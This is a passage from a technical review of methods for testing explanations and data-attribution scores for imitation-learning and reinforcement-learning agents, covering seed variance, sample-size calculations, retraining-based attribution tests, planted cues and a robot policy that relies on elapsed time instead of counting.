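Agents that behave identically may still reach their decisions in different ways. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 behaviour cloning policies on the same data for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and how likely it is, they established that 82 of the policies behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

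Gradient-based importance scores nevertheless ranked the input features differently across policies. For some policies, fuel came second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while for others the order was reversed. When Gross and colleagues raised the number of jobs from five to seven, five such policies had a 0%, 100%, 0%, 17.6% and 94% chance of completing them all.

The divergence on the longer task is better evidence of internal differences than the rankings are. Many of the rankings differ by only a place or two, and nobody tested whether they were faithful. Gross and colleagues also did not check whether a policy's ranking predicted how the policy would fail.

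This problem is limited for claims about demonstrations, because they concern the behaviour that training produces, but it is serious for claims about features. All 82 policies would get the same score on any test of behaviour in the five-job task, so a retrained agent could match the original's behaviour exactly while relying on different inputs.

### Separating subsets, seeds and episodes

When a tester trains R agents on each of M random subsets and evaluates each agent for E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

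σ_S²/M + σ_T²/(MR) + σ_E²/(MRE)

The three terms come from the choice of subset, the training seed and the evaluation episodes. More episodes shrink only the last term. A sound comparison can follow these steps:

1. Choose the main outcome and data budget before training any agents.
2. Run a pilot with several random subsets and at least two seeds for each.
3. Average each agent's episodes into one number, and treat that number as one observation.
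4. Use the same initial weights and test situations in both groups where possible, and check whether the paired results correlate.
5. Calculate how many agents the comparison needs, with a threshold corrected for the number of tests.
6. Train the agents and compare the groups with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, or with a paired test if pairing worked.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates how much variance is due to the training subset rather than the seed. It averages the variance between seeds within each subset, divides that by the number of seeds per subset, and subtracts the result from the variance of the subset averages. The seed variance was 3.43 times the subset variance on CIFAR-10, but only 0.19 and 0.39 times on two language tasks. With one model per subset, differences between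 models would therefore mostly reflect the seed on CIFAR-10 and the training data on the language tasks.

The ratio λ also affects any test that correlates predictions with retraining results, because noise divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of seeds per subset. At λ = 3.43, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.29 with one seed per subset and 0.46 with five. Vary and colleagues found it more efficient to train two seeds on many subsets and correct for the noise than to average many seeds on a few subsets.

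If the tester only wants the average performance of random selections, each new agent should get a new subset. Training 40 agents on 40 different subsets divides the subset variance by 40, whereas training five agents on each of eight subsets divides it by only 8. The tester still needs to train several agents on each of a few subsets to estimate the seed variance.

*Same Label, Different Interface* (2026), a robot-learning experiment with ten policies per condition, tested each policy in 128 environments but counted it as one observation. Li and colleagues' results on a simulated task, in which agents push a T-shaped block, show why. Five agents trained on clean data succeeded 72.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5.25 points between agents. Three trained on data that included misleading demonstrations averaged 57.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.40. The standard error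 of the difference is √(5.25²/5 + 5.40²/3) = 3.9 points, which gives t = 3.8 and p = 0.018. Each agent played 250 episodes. Treating all 2,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points and a p-value below one in a billion, even though there were only eight agents.

If two groups share seeds and their results have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, pairing the results by seed changes the variance of the estimated difference from 2σ²/n to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. This reduces the variance when ρ is positive, has no effect when ρ is zero, and increases it when ρ is negative. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in an economic simulation. With 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and pairing narrowed the 95% interval for one effect on inequality from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052,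 −0.027].

Retraining tests may benefit less from shared seeds, because the same seed doesn't necessarily produce the same random events. For example, two training sets of different sizes will be shuffled differently. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends separate random generators for the agent and the environment, so that an extra random draw in one doesn't shift the other. If the pilot shows no correlation between runs that share a seed, the tester should treat the groups as independent.

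### How many agents a comparison needs

For two independent groups with the same standard deviation σ between agents, the number of agents per group is approximately

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² σ²/δ² + z_α²/4

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z_β is 0.84. The last term is a correction for small groups.

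The block-pushing agents had a standard deviation of about 5.3 points. To detect a 5-point difference between groups like these, a tester needs 19 agents per group (2 × 7.84 × 28.1/25 + 0.96 = 18.6, rounded up), or 38 training runs in all. The table also gives the numbers after a Bonferroni correction for three and fifteen tests.

| Difference to detect | One test | Three tests | Fifteen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
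| 10 points | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 5 points | 19 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 points | 112 | 149 | 203 |

Comparing agent groups at five data budgets in each of three games, for example, takes fifteen tests. A tester can cut this to three by summarising each group's curve of performance against budget as one number per game. If agents are paired and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a single test for a 5-point difference needs only about 11 pairs.

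Running more episodes per agent reduces evaluation noise but not training noise. With 250 episodes per agent, evaluation noise contributes about 3 points to the standard deviation of 5.3, and training contributes √(5.3² − 3²), or about 4.4. Even unlimited episodes would reduce the requirement only from 19 agents to 14. With 25 episodes per agent, it would rise to about 71. If the random baseline also varies by subset, its variance is larger, and the sum of the two groups' variances replaces 2σ² in the formula.

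By the same formula, an experiment with five agents per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two standard deviations, and one with ten per group has the same chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3. Many importance rankings probably have smaller effects than that.

The least reliable part of the calculation is the estimate of σ, because a small pilot tends to underestimate it. In an example by Colas and colleagues, an unlucky pilot of five runs would lead a tester to plan for 7 seeds per group when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs and a final sample larger than the formula gives. If 20 pilot runs are not feasible, repeating the calculation with σ increased by 50% shows how much the plan depends on the estimate. For a 5-point difference, the increase raises the required number of agents per group from 19 to 41.

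## Testing claims about which training trajectories shaped a policy

Comparing two groups of retrained agents can take dozens of training runs, so it is impractical to do this for every demonstration in a large dataset. Data attribution methods instead predict how a policy would change if particular training data were missing. Researchers check the scores these methods produce in two ways. In a prediction test, they retrain policies on altered data and compare the measured changes with the predicted ones. In a selection test, they train a policy on the highest-scored data and measure whether it performs better. Only the prediction test checks whether the scores correctly predict the data's effect on the policy, because selected data can improve performance for other reasons, such as the scores favoring short or smooth recordings.

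### Leave-one-out, influence functions and datamodels

The most direct way to score a training example i is to train once with it and once without it:

τᵢ = f(D) − f(D without i)

Here D is the dataset and f(D) is some outcome for a policy trained on it, such as its return or the probability that it turns right at a red sign. A positive score means the example raises the outcome. Scoring 100 demonstrations this way takes 101 training runs, and more to average out seed noise. This method also gives redundant examples a score of zero. In the example with 100 demonstrations, any 3 of the 10 with a red sign are enough for the policy to learn the right turn, so each of the 10 scores 0.

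An influence function estimates the same quantity from a single trained model, by calculating how the outcome would respond if example i counted slightly less in training:

τᵢ ≈ −(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

where n is the number of examples, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, ∇f is the gradient of the outcome, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Suppose a policy consists of one number, the robot's speed, and training sets it to the average of five demonstrated speeds: 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The speed is then 3. With the loss ½(speed − demonstrated speed)², H is 1 and the gradient for the last demonstration is 3 − 7 = −4, so its influence is 4/5 = 0.8. Actually removing it lowers the speed from 3 to 2, a change of 1. The estimate is too small because it extrapolates from a slight reduction in weight to a complete removal.

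In deep networks, where the loss has a far more complicated shape, such estimates can be much worse. Datamodels avoid the extrapolation by learning from real retraining results. The researcher trains models on m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ and chooses the scores that minimise

(1/m) Σⱼ (Σ_{i in Sⱼ} τᵢ − f(Sⱼ))² + λ Σᵢ |τᵢ|

The first term fits the summed scores of each subset to its measured outcome, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes unneeded scores towards zero. R2RISE similarly estimates its scores from random subsets. According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), accurate datamodels may require training tens or hundreds of thousands of models.

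TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, compresses the gradients with random projections, and applies a formula known to work for logistic regression. On an image task and a language task, it predicted retraining results about as well as datamodels and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. The linear approximation introduces error, however. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses this error when estimating an example's influence on the model's output for that same example. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, but so does the estimated influence, so a larger dataset does not guarantee a smaller relative error.

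### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the standard prediction test, the linear datamodeling score. The tester draws random subsets of equal size from the training data, trains a model on each, and predicts each outcome by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.

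Suppose a method scores four demonstrations, A to D, at 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for their influence on the probability that a robot turns right. A tester trains four robots on two demonstrations each.

| Subset | Predicted | Actual | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |

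The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. With four subsets this is weak evidence, because a random ordering would score at least 0.8 one time in six. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 models. They also average the score over many test examples. This averaging helps less when the outcome is a single number such as an agent's return.

Because the score depends only on ranks, the method would still score 0.8 if all its predictions were ten times too small. To check whether the predicted changes are the right size, a tester has to compare their values with the actual changes.

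The size of the subsets also affects how informative the test is. In the example with 100 demonstrations, a random half contains fewer than 3 with a red sign only about 5% of the time. Out of 100 retrained robots, about 95 would learn the turn, and the score would depend on the other five. If each subset contained 20 demonstrations, about two thirds of the robots would fail to learn the turn, and the test would be much more informative. Even then, a good score on random subsets would not show that the method can predict the effect of removing all the top-ranked demonstrations at once, because the effects of individual demonstrations do not simply add up.

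### Removing clusters of trajectories

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, brought data attribution to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They scored groups of trajectories rather than single steps. As *TREX* (2026), a later method for agents with several objectives, points out, an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences. The procedure is:

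1. Encode every trajectory as a list of numbers, using a network that processes sequences.
2. Group trajectories with similar encodings into clusters.
3. For each cluster, train a new policy on all the data except that cluster, and combine the encodings of the remaining trajectories into a summary of the reduced dataset.
4. In the state to be explained, compare each new policy's action with the original policy's, and keep the clusters whose removal changed the action most.
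5. If several clusters are left, attribute the decision to the one whose removal changed the summary of the dataset least.

In the corridor example, the demonstrations might form a blue-sign cluster and a red-sign cluster. Only the policy trained without the red-sign cluster goes left at a red sign, so the method attributes turning right there to that cluster.

These attributions come from actually retraining the policy, so they don't rely on an approximation of its effect. However, the method can attribute an action to a cluster even when no cluster matters. Suppose seed noise alone would make a policy retrained on the full data pick a different action in this state 10% of the time. With eight clusters, at least one of the eight new policies would differ by chance 57% of the time, and the method would attribute the action to that policy's cluster. Retraining several policies on the full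 data would show how often seed noise alone changes the action.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce four claims from this work. They found partial support for three: that policies trained on fewer trajectories estimate a lower value for the starting state, that trajectories in the same cluster show similar high-level patterns, and that trajectories far from the current state can influence a decision. The Atari game Q\*Bert was an exception. Even if the claim about starting values held everywhere, it would be little evidence for the attributions, because removing a random group of trajectories might lower the value just as much.

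They could not support the fourth claim, that people correctly identify the trajectories the method attributes a decision to, because the original experiment was too limited. Deshmukh and colleagues reported that people wrongly attributed the factors behind a decision 30% of the time in a simple grid task. In any case, agreement between people and the method would show that its attributions are plausible, not that they are faithful, and a disagreement is a human error only if the method is right.

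A long trajectory can contain several behaviours, so attributing an action to the whole trajectory may be too coarse. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute actions to shorter segments. A network converts stretches of states and actions into discrete codes, and a clustering algorithm groups the codes into behaviours. In the game Seaquest, for example, one group contained segments where the submarine refills its oxygen. The researchers then train a separate behaviour cloning model on each group and attribute an action to the group whose model best predicts it.

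This measures resemblance without removing any training data. For example, "driving down the corridor" and "approaching the dock" might both consist of forward moves. The corridor model may then predict the robot's last move before the dock perfectly, even if the robot learned that move entirely from the approach segments. Testing which segments taught the move would require retraining the robot without each group. The clustering also needs checking, because the printed formula makes the link between two codes stronger the further apart they are, the opposite of its stated purpose.

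### CUPID and a demonstration's effect on return

Most attribution methods predict a model's loss on recorded data, but an imitation agent's success depends on the situations that its own actions lead to. CUPID therefore estimates each demonstration's influence on the expected return. An ordinary influence function would need the gradient of the return, which depends on unknown properties of the environment. Agia and colleagues avoid this with an identity from reinforcement learning that needs only rollouts and their results:

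Ψ(ξ) = average over rollouts of (R/T) × Σ I

R is 1 for a successful rollout and −1 for a failure, and T is its number of steps. I is the influence of one step of demonstration ξ on the log-probability of one action in the rollout, and the sum covers every pair of demonstration step and rollout action. A demonstration's score therefore rises when it makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and falls when it does the same for failed ones. If the sum divided by T is 0.6 and 0.2 in two successful rollouts and 0.5 in a failed one, the demonstration scores (0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5)/3 = 0.1. The estimate is noisy with few rollouts. In three simulated tasks, the rankings settled after 25 to 100 rollouts.

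CUPID's data selection was also tested on a real robot arm. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf, and the training data had twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of picking it up. When Agia and colleagues shifted the bin's weight so that sliding no longer worked, the original policy failed every time. With CUPID's selection, success rose to between 84% and 88%, about the same as with an oracle given the robust strategy. In another task, the robot had learned to pull a book out horizontally whenever the background was white, even with a second book on top. Success rose from 44% to 84% when CUPID removed half the data. Each figure comes from 25 rollouts of one policy.

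In simulation, policies trained on CUPID's selections consistently matched or beat those trained on selections by DemInf, a method that favours diverse and predictable recordings. DemInf had nevertheless picked more demonstrations from skilled operators. Combining CUPID with a quality score gave the best policies in simulation but hurt performance in the bin and book tasks.

The bin and book results also provide some evidence about the scores, because CUPID gave lower scores to the demonstrations that the experimenters had reason to hold responsible. But these experiments compare policies trained on different selections of demonstrations, rather than comparing the predicted and measured changes in return when the same demonstrations are removed. A ranking that only separates two strategies could do well in these experiments and still be useless for telling individual demonstrations apart.

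### DataMIL and its cheaper proxy

*DataMIL* scores the data without rollouts by replacing the success rate with the negative behaviour cloning loss on a small held-out set of demonstrations of the target task. One version fits a datamodel to many trained policies. The other, which is practical for larger policies, differentiates through the whole training process to calculate how the loss would change if each training example had slightly more or less weight. Both versions score groups of examples, such as segments or whole trajectories, because the effect of a single example is hard to distinguish from noise.

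*DataMIL* tested how much this substitution reduced success on a task in which a simulated arm moves an object past a wall. It compared three ways of selecting the top 10% of the data, using a datamodel of real success rates, a datamodel of the proxy, or the differentiation method. Success fell slightly from each method to the next but remained far above that of a policy trained on all the data. The pool mixed expert recordings with poor exploratory ones from many tasks, so coarse distinctions were enough to select good data. The proxy may work less well for choosing among similar demonstrations of one task.

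Selecting 10% of the data with *DataMIL* gave about 10% better performance than the best earlier method across 50 simulated tasks, each with five target demonstrations. *DataMIL* also had the highest average performance on ten longer tasks, selecting from 4,500 demonstrations. The main comparisons in simulation were with similarity-based selections, the full data and the target demonstrations alone, but not with random selections of the same size. The real-robot experiments included random selections, and *DataMIL* beat them, even for a robot that was not in the data pool.

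### Selection without training, and choosing what to record

*DataMIL* did less well in a later comparison. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* calls its training-free method PICKER. A candidate is useful if the pretrained policy represents its situation as similar to one in the target task and makes an error in the same direction in both. If a robot steers too far left in both situations, correcting it in one should correct it in the other. For a policy whose last layer is linear, this follows from the gradients of that layer:

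gradient alignment = (φ · φⱼ) × (e · eⱼ)

where φ and e are the policy's representation and error for the candidate, and φⱼ and eⱼ those for the target. PICKER uses a normalised version of this product. The table gives success rates (%), averaged over three training seeds in the LIBERO-100 experiments, for policies trained on the target demonstrations plus a selection of equal size.

| Benchmark and policy | Target data only | Random | *DataMIL* | PICKER |
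|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-100, Octo-Small | 31.8 | 30.9 | 30.8 | 35.3 |
| LIBERO-100, SmolVLA | 25.2 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| LIBERO-X, Octo-Small | 16.9 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 18.0 |
| LIBERO-X, SmolVLA | 15.1 | 15.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 |
| RoboCasa365, Octo-Small | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

*DataMIL* was never more than about a point better than random selection. On LIBERO-100 with Octo-Small, it took 505 minutes per task to make its selection, compared with 2 for PICKER. Each method here had to make one selection for all the target tasks together, so these results do not contradict the original ones. When each LIBERO-100 task had its own selection, PICKER's lead over random selection was 4.8 points with 50 demonstrations and 0.5 with 450.

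In the same comparison, the researchers repeated the selection of 45 demonstrations with a different seed. PICKER kept about 43 of them, but the methods that train on the candidates kept only about 26 to 32. A list that changes that much with the seed cannot reliably explain which demonstrations matter, although it can still be good enough for selecting data.

A small prediction test supports the reasoning behind PICKER. The researchers took one training step on each of four candidate samples and measured the loss on other target demonstrations. The loss fell by 17.6% and 6.6% for the two samples whose errors pointed the same way as the target's, and rose by 12.1% and 4.4% for the two whose errors pointed the other way. But four chosen examples cannot establish a general pattern, and the test measured loss after one step, not success after full training.

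Replacing PICKER's approximation with an exact calculation of gradient alignment at the layer that reads the observation lowered success on LIBERO-100 from 35.3% to 32.0%. The exact version chose demonstrations with unusually large gradients, none of them from the scenes of the target tasks. The drop is uncertain because the experiment used three seeds and the standard deviations were about 2 to 3 points. The result still illustrates why a selection test is a poor substitute for a prediction test, because a better estimate of how one training step affects the loss may not identify the data that produces the best policy.

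*GUILD* uses attribution to decide which demonstrations to record next. A vision-language model proposes tasks, the robot's operators record a few demonstrations of each, and attribution scores determine which task gets the next batch. The method then recalculates the scores, because the tenth recording of a task is usually less useful than the first.

In simulation, *GUILD* matched or beat every other method on three target tasks. Random collection did much worse, but it also lacked the model's proposals, so the fair control for the scores is a version that divides the recordings evenly among the proposed tasks. With real robots that could record any task, *GUILD* beat this version by about 25% on average. In simulation, its datasets also led to better policies on average than datasets planned by eight roboticists, while the even division did about as well as the roboticists. These are again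 selection tests, but the same procedure would become a prediction test if it recorded whether each batch improved the policy by as much as its score predicted.

### When the agent collects its own data

All these methods assume a fixed dataset. An agent that learns by acting produces its own data, so removing an early experience also changes its later ones. Suppose the delivery robot is still learning and finds the dock in only 1 of 100 episodes. If learning from that episode raises its success rate to 5%, the next 100 episodes will contain about five successes to learn from, instead of perhaps one. Deleting the first success from the log but keeping the later ones would greatly underestimate its importance.

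Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. The training algorithm PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the policy on it. Within one round the batch is fixed, so they score each record i by how much it contributed to that round's update:

Iᵢ = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, zᵢ)

The sum covers the training steps that used record zᵢ, θⱼ are the weights at step j, and L is the objective that PPO maximises. The outcome f is either the log-probability of a chosen action or a stand-in for the return that is higher when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. The records with the most negative scores for return tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In a simple grid world, many of these records had a bad move marked as good or a good move marked as bad.

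Hu and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the negatively scored records from one round and repeating the update from the same starting weights. Returns were consistently higher than after the original update. This suggests that the negative sign was correct for the group as a whole, but doesn't show that it was correct for each record.

Hu and colleagues then filtered the records in every round of training. Across six environments, filtered training matched ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while dropping a similar share of records at random made training worse. The random control makes this a strong selection test, although they tried several filtering shares and reported the best. Deleting all the negatively scored records was often not the best choice, probably because the effect of removing many records is not the sum of their individual effects. They acknowledge that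 their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation, so the scores don't show what the final agent would have been like without a given record.

### Removing one person's corrections

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, computed the full counterfactual in two simulated tasks. Three scripted users took turns correcting a robot over four sessions each, and the robot retrained after every session. To find out what policy the robot would have learned without one user, Pathak and Krishna reran the entire deployment without that user's sessions, so the other users saw a different robot and gave different corrections. They also tested whether methods that use only the log could produce the same policy, because an operator can't rerun a deployment with real users.

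The usual approach, deleting the user's data and retraining on the rest in one pass, gave the wrong policy. In the delivery task, its actions were 1.30 times as far from the counterfactual policy's as training noise alone would explain. The main cause was that retraining in one pass lost the original order of training. Replaying the remaining sessions in that order gave a policy as close to the counterfactual one as training noise allowed. The removed user's influence on other users' corrections was not the main cause, since the ratio was still 1.30 in a control experiment that ruled out such influence by having everyone correct the original robot, before any user had trained it.

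That worked when users took over control completely. It failed when they only nudged the robot, because the log then recorded a mixture:

a = (1 − α) a_robot + α a_user

When α = 0.3, each recorded correction is 70% the robot's own action and 30% the action the user wants. Suppose user A has taught the robot to steer at 1.0, and user B wants 0. B's recorded correction is 0.7. Without A, the robot might have steered at 0.2, and B's correction would have been 0.14. Deleting A's data leaves B's 0.7 in the log. At this correction strength, no method that Pathak and Krishna tried recovered the policy the robot would have learned without A. Recalculating the corrections from each user's true preference hardly reduced the distance to that policy, because A had also changed which situations the others corrected.

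They also tested directly how well attribution predicts influence. Six users with random preferences corrected the robot, and rerunning the deployment without each user in turn showed that user's true influence on the robot's behaviour. The table gives the average rank correlation between this true influence and four estimates computed from the log.

| Estimate | Users take over | Users nudge (α = 0.3) |
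|---|---|---|
| Replay without the user | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Replay without each of the user's sessions in turn | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Gradient estimate without retraining | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Count of the user's relevant corrections | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Random ranking | −0.01 | 0.05 |

Replaying the training without each user took about 18,000 training steps and ranked the users no better than counting their corrections. However, replay correctly identified the most influential user in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 17% for counting. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replay identified that user in 85% to 95% of runs. An operator can reasonably use replay to find a single harmful user, but not to rank several ordinary ones. The low correlations between estimated and true influence may partly reflect noise in the true values, because each was measured from only one rerun and training noise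 was nearly as large as the effect of removing a user.

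## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Pathak and Krishna could check attribution scores against the truth because they could rerun their whole simulation. For most agents the right answer isn't available, but a tester can create one in three ways. Building an environment whose workings are fully specified gives exact answers about the game. Training an agent to rely on a planted cue gives one known thing that the agent relies on. Running the agent on edited states shows what it does in those states, which the tester can compare with what the explanation implies.

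### A fully specified Atari console

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 as two independent programs. The program on each cartridge, the 128 bytes of memory and the rules for drawing the screen are all open to inspection. They validated both versions against Xitari, the emulator DeepMind released with the deep Q-network. For each of 64 games, they ran a fixed sequence of actions, compared every byte of memory and all 33,600 pixels in every frame, and found no differences. The comparison also exposed a bug in Xitari that made one game's demo screen differ on every run.

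An ordinary emulator is useless to gradient methods because its steps are discrete. Maier and colleagues therefore write each memory read as a sum over all bytes:

read(r, a) = Σᵢ [i = a] rᵢ

where r is the memory, a is the address, and the bracket is 1 for the byte at that address and 0 for all others. The result is the same as before, but now it has a derivative, which is 1 for the byte that the console read and 0 for the rest. For yes-or-no steps such as branches, the program computes the exact result but uses the slope of a smooth approximation for the gradient. The game therefore runs exactly as on the original machine, while the gradients are substitutes, since the real machine has none.

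These tests have so far covered only gradients, in one scene of Space Invaders. The joystick moves the player's cannon, so a correct map of the joystick's effect on the screen should highlight the cannon. The plain gradient was zero everywhere, wrongly implying that the joystick has no effect, because it vanished at the step that turns the cannon's position into a column of pixels. With a smooth version of that step, the whole gradient fell on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the scores for how much each joystick input moves the cannon right were +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left, and 0 for up and down.

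Only a known answer could expose this wrong attribution. But the repair depended on knowing where the gradient vanished, which nobody would know for a trained network. Maier and colleagues did not rank attribution methods or study a trained agent, and they say the console is not yet a benchmark for explanations.

A tester can also know how a game works without knowing how an agent decides. If the delivery robot turns right because it sees the cleaning trolley, an explanation that credits the sign is wrong about why the robot turned, even though it is right about the corridor. Likewise, a tester can use the console to find which byte holds a missile's position and which pixels that byte lights up, but has to intervene on the agent to learn whether the missile affects its decisions.

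### Planting a cue

The idea of planting a cue in an imitation agent's observations comes from a mistake that such agents make on their own. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy cloned from a human driver, whose observations include the car's dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

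"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" printed the previous action as a number in the corner of the screen in three Atari games and trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without the number. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. Demonstrators often repeat an action, so the number predicts the next action well in the recordings. But when the policy plays for itself, the number shows the policy's own last action, even if that was a mistake.

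Policies can also come to rely on misleading cues that nobody planted. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which giving a policy the car's past positions improved its predictions but nearly halved the distance it drove and nearly doubled its collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the previous action as a common cue of this kind for policies that see a history of observations.

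De Haan and colleagues also recovered the true causes of the demonstrator's actions by running policies with different inputs masked and fitting a regression to their returns. In Pong, this method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. That correctly identifies what a Pong player should look at, but it would be the wrong explanation of the policy that had learned to copy the number. A tester who treated it as the correct explanation of that policy would penalise faithful methods.

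Greydanus and colleagues had already used a planted cue to test their saliency maps. They trained agents to predict a strong player's actions in three Atari games, and encoded the correct action in a row of pixels at the top of each frame. Control agents saw random values there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. When 31 students were asked which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, 35.5% picked the control agent before seeing the maps and 58.1% picked it afterward.

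This is good evidence that the method can reveal a strong cue in a known place. However, Greydanus and colleagues inferred from the agents' training that they relied on the hints, and did not measure how much. In some frames the maps also highlighted the ball. Without a separate measurement, we can't tell whether the maps were wrong or the agent used both the ball and the hints.

### Checking that the agent uses the cue

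Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured reliance on a cue directly, though for image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to one age group's X-rays in the training data. After training, they added the tag to untagged X-rays that the classifier had not assigned to that group and counted how often its answer switched to that group. They treated a classifier as relying on a cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue they tested.

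The same check works for the robot whose right-turn demonstrations all had a trolley near the junction. The tester collects 200 junction frames in which there is no trolley and the robot goes left, then adds a trolley to each. If the robot now goes right in 180 of them, its score is 0.90. A control robot, trained with trolleys placed at random, might go right in 8, for a score of 0.04. Adding a bin of the same size instead would show whether any new object has this effect. Repeating the check in full rollouts would also show whether the robot recovers from a wrong turn, which single frames cannot show.

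A tester can score an explanation method using verified agents of both kinds. Suppose the method explains ten trolley robots and ten controls on the same frames. The tester records the share of importance that falls on the trolley for each robot, then compares every trolley robot with every control. If the trolley robot has the larger share in 93 of the 100 pairs, the method scores 0.93, where chance is 0.5. A method that highlights any conspicuous object would score about 0.5, even though its maps for the trolley robots look correct. For a data attribution method, the tester checks whether it attributes the right turn to the demonstrations that contain a trolley.

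Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, wrote the cue into the agent's program, so they did not need to verify it. Their simulated car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students were asked to identify the cue. Four of the eight who could search for video clips with their own queries got it exactly right, compared with one of the five who watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out important moments. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, and their scores also differed at the start. After two sample videos, the HIGHLIGHTS group's first guesses averaged 2.0 points out of 3 and the search group's averaged 1.0. The HIGHLIGHTS group's average then fell to 1.4, while the search group's rose to 1.9.

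### A robot that reads the clock

Robots with memory provide a current example of a shortcut that nobody planted. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a policy that stores 32 frames sampled evenly from the episode so far, each stamped with its time step. In one simulated task, the robot has to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. The demonstrations proceed at a steady pace, so elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy. A policy can therefore learn to rely on elapsed time instead of counting.

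Zhang and An established this with a series of interventions, each over 50 episodes of the cube task.

| Intervention | Successes | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | |
| Two 5-second pauses | 16 | Waiting makes the robot fail |
| The same pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | The cause is the memory of the pause, not the interruption |
| No pause, time stamps multiplied by 1.5 | 18 | The policy reads the stamps |
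| Two pauses, policy trained without time stamps | 21 | The stamps are not the only clue |

On a second counting task, the pauses cut the number of successful episodes from 44 to 10. Two runs of the same condition could differ by 8 episodes, but these effects are much larger.

The kind of failure is as informative as the number of failures. With a faster clock, every failure was an early button press, and with a slower clock the robot made extra repetitions. Zhang and An also used longer pauses to distinguish between two versions of the explanation. If the policy reads the clock, two 15-second pauses should make it press the button after at most one repetition, however many the task requires. If it counts each pause as one repetition or so, the press should come later in longer tasks. They set the criterion before running new episodes on a retrained copy of the policy. All 29 early presses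 came after at most one repetition.

The policy without time stamps still failed because the pause frames took up places in its memory. Replacing those frames with copies of the last frame before the pause did not help, so their content was not the cause. It is still unclear which feature of the occupied places this policy uses. All the experiments were in simulation, and most of the causal analysis covers one family of policies.

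Zhang and An tested policies rather than explanation methods, but explanations can be checked against their results. When the robot presses the button too early, a faithful method should give high importance to the time stamps in the first policy and to the stored pause frames in the second. A heat map of the current camera image could not reveal either shortcut, because neither is in the image. In a stricter test, the method would have to predict, before anyone runs the robot, the effect of changing the clock.

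*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces another unplanned shortcut, in which robots follow a visual cue instead of the instruction. The experiments block the policy's attention to one type of input at a time and measure how far the action moves towards or away from the cue. Visual input pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers. The instruction could correct this later, but only weakly in the policies most prone to the shortcut. The known answer covers only whole inputs, such as images or language, so it can't be used to judge between two heat maps that highlight different parts of an image.

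### Predicting what the agent does in edited states

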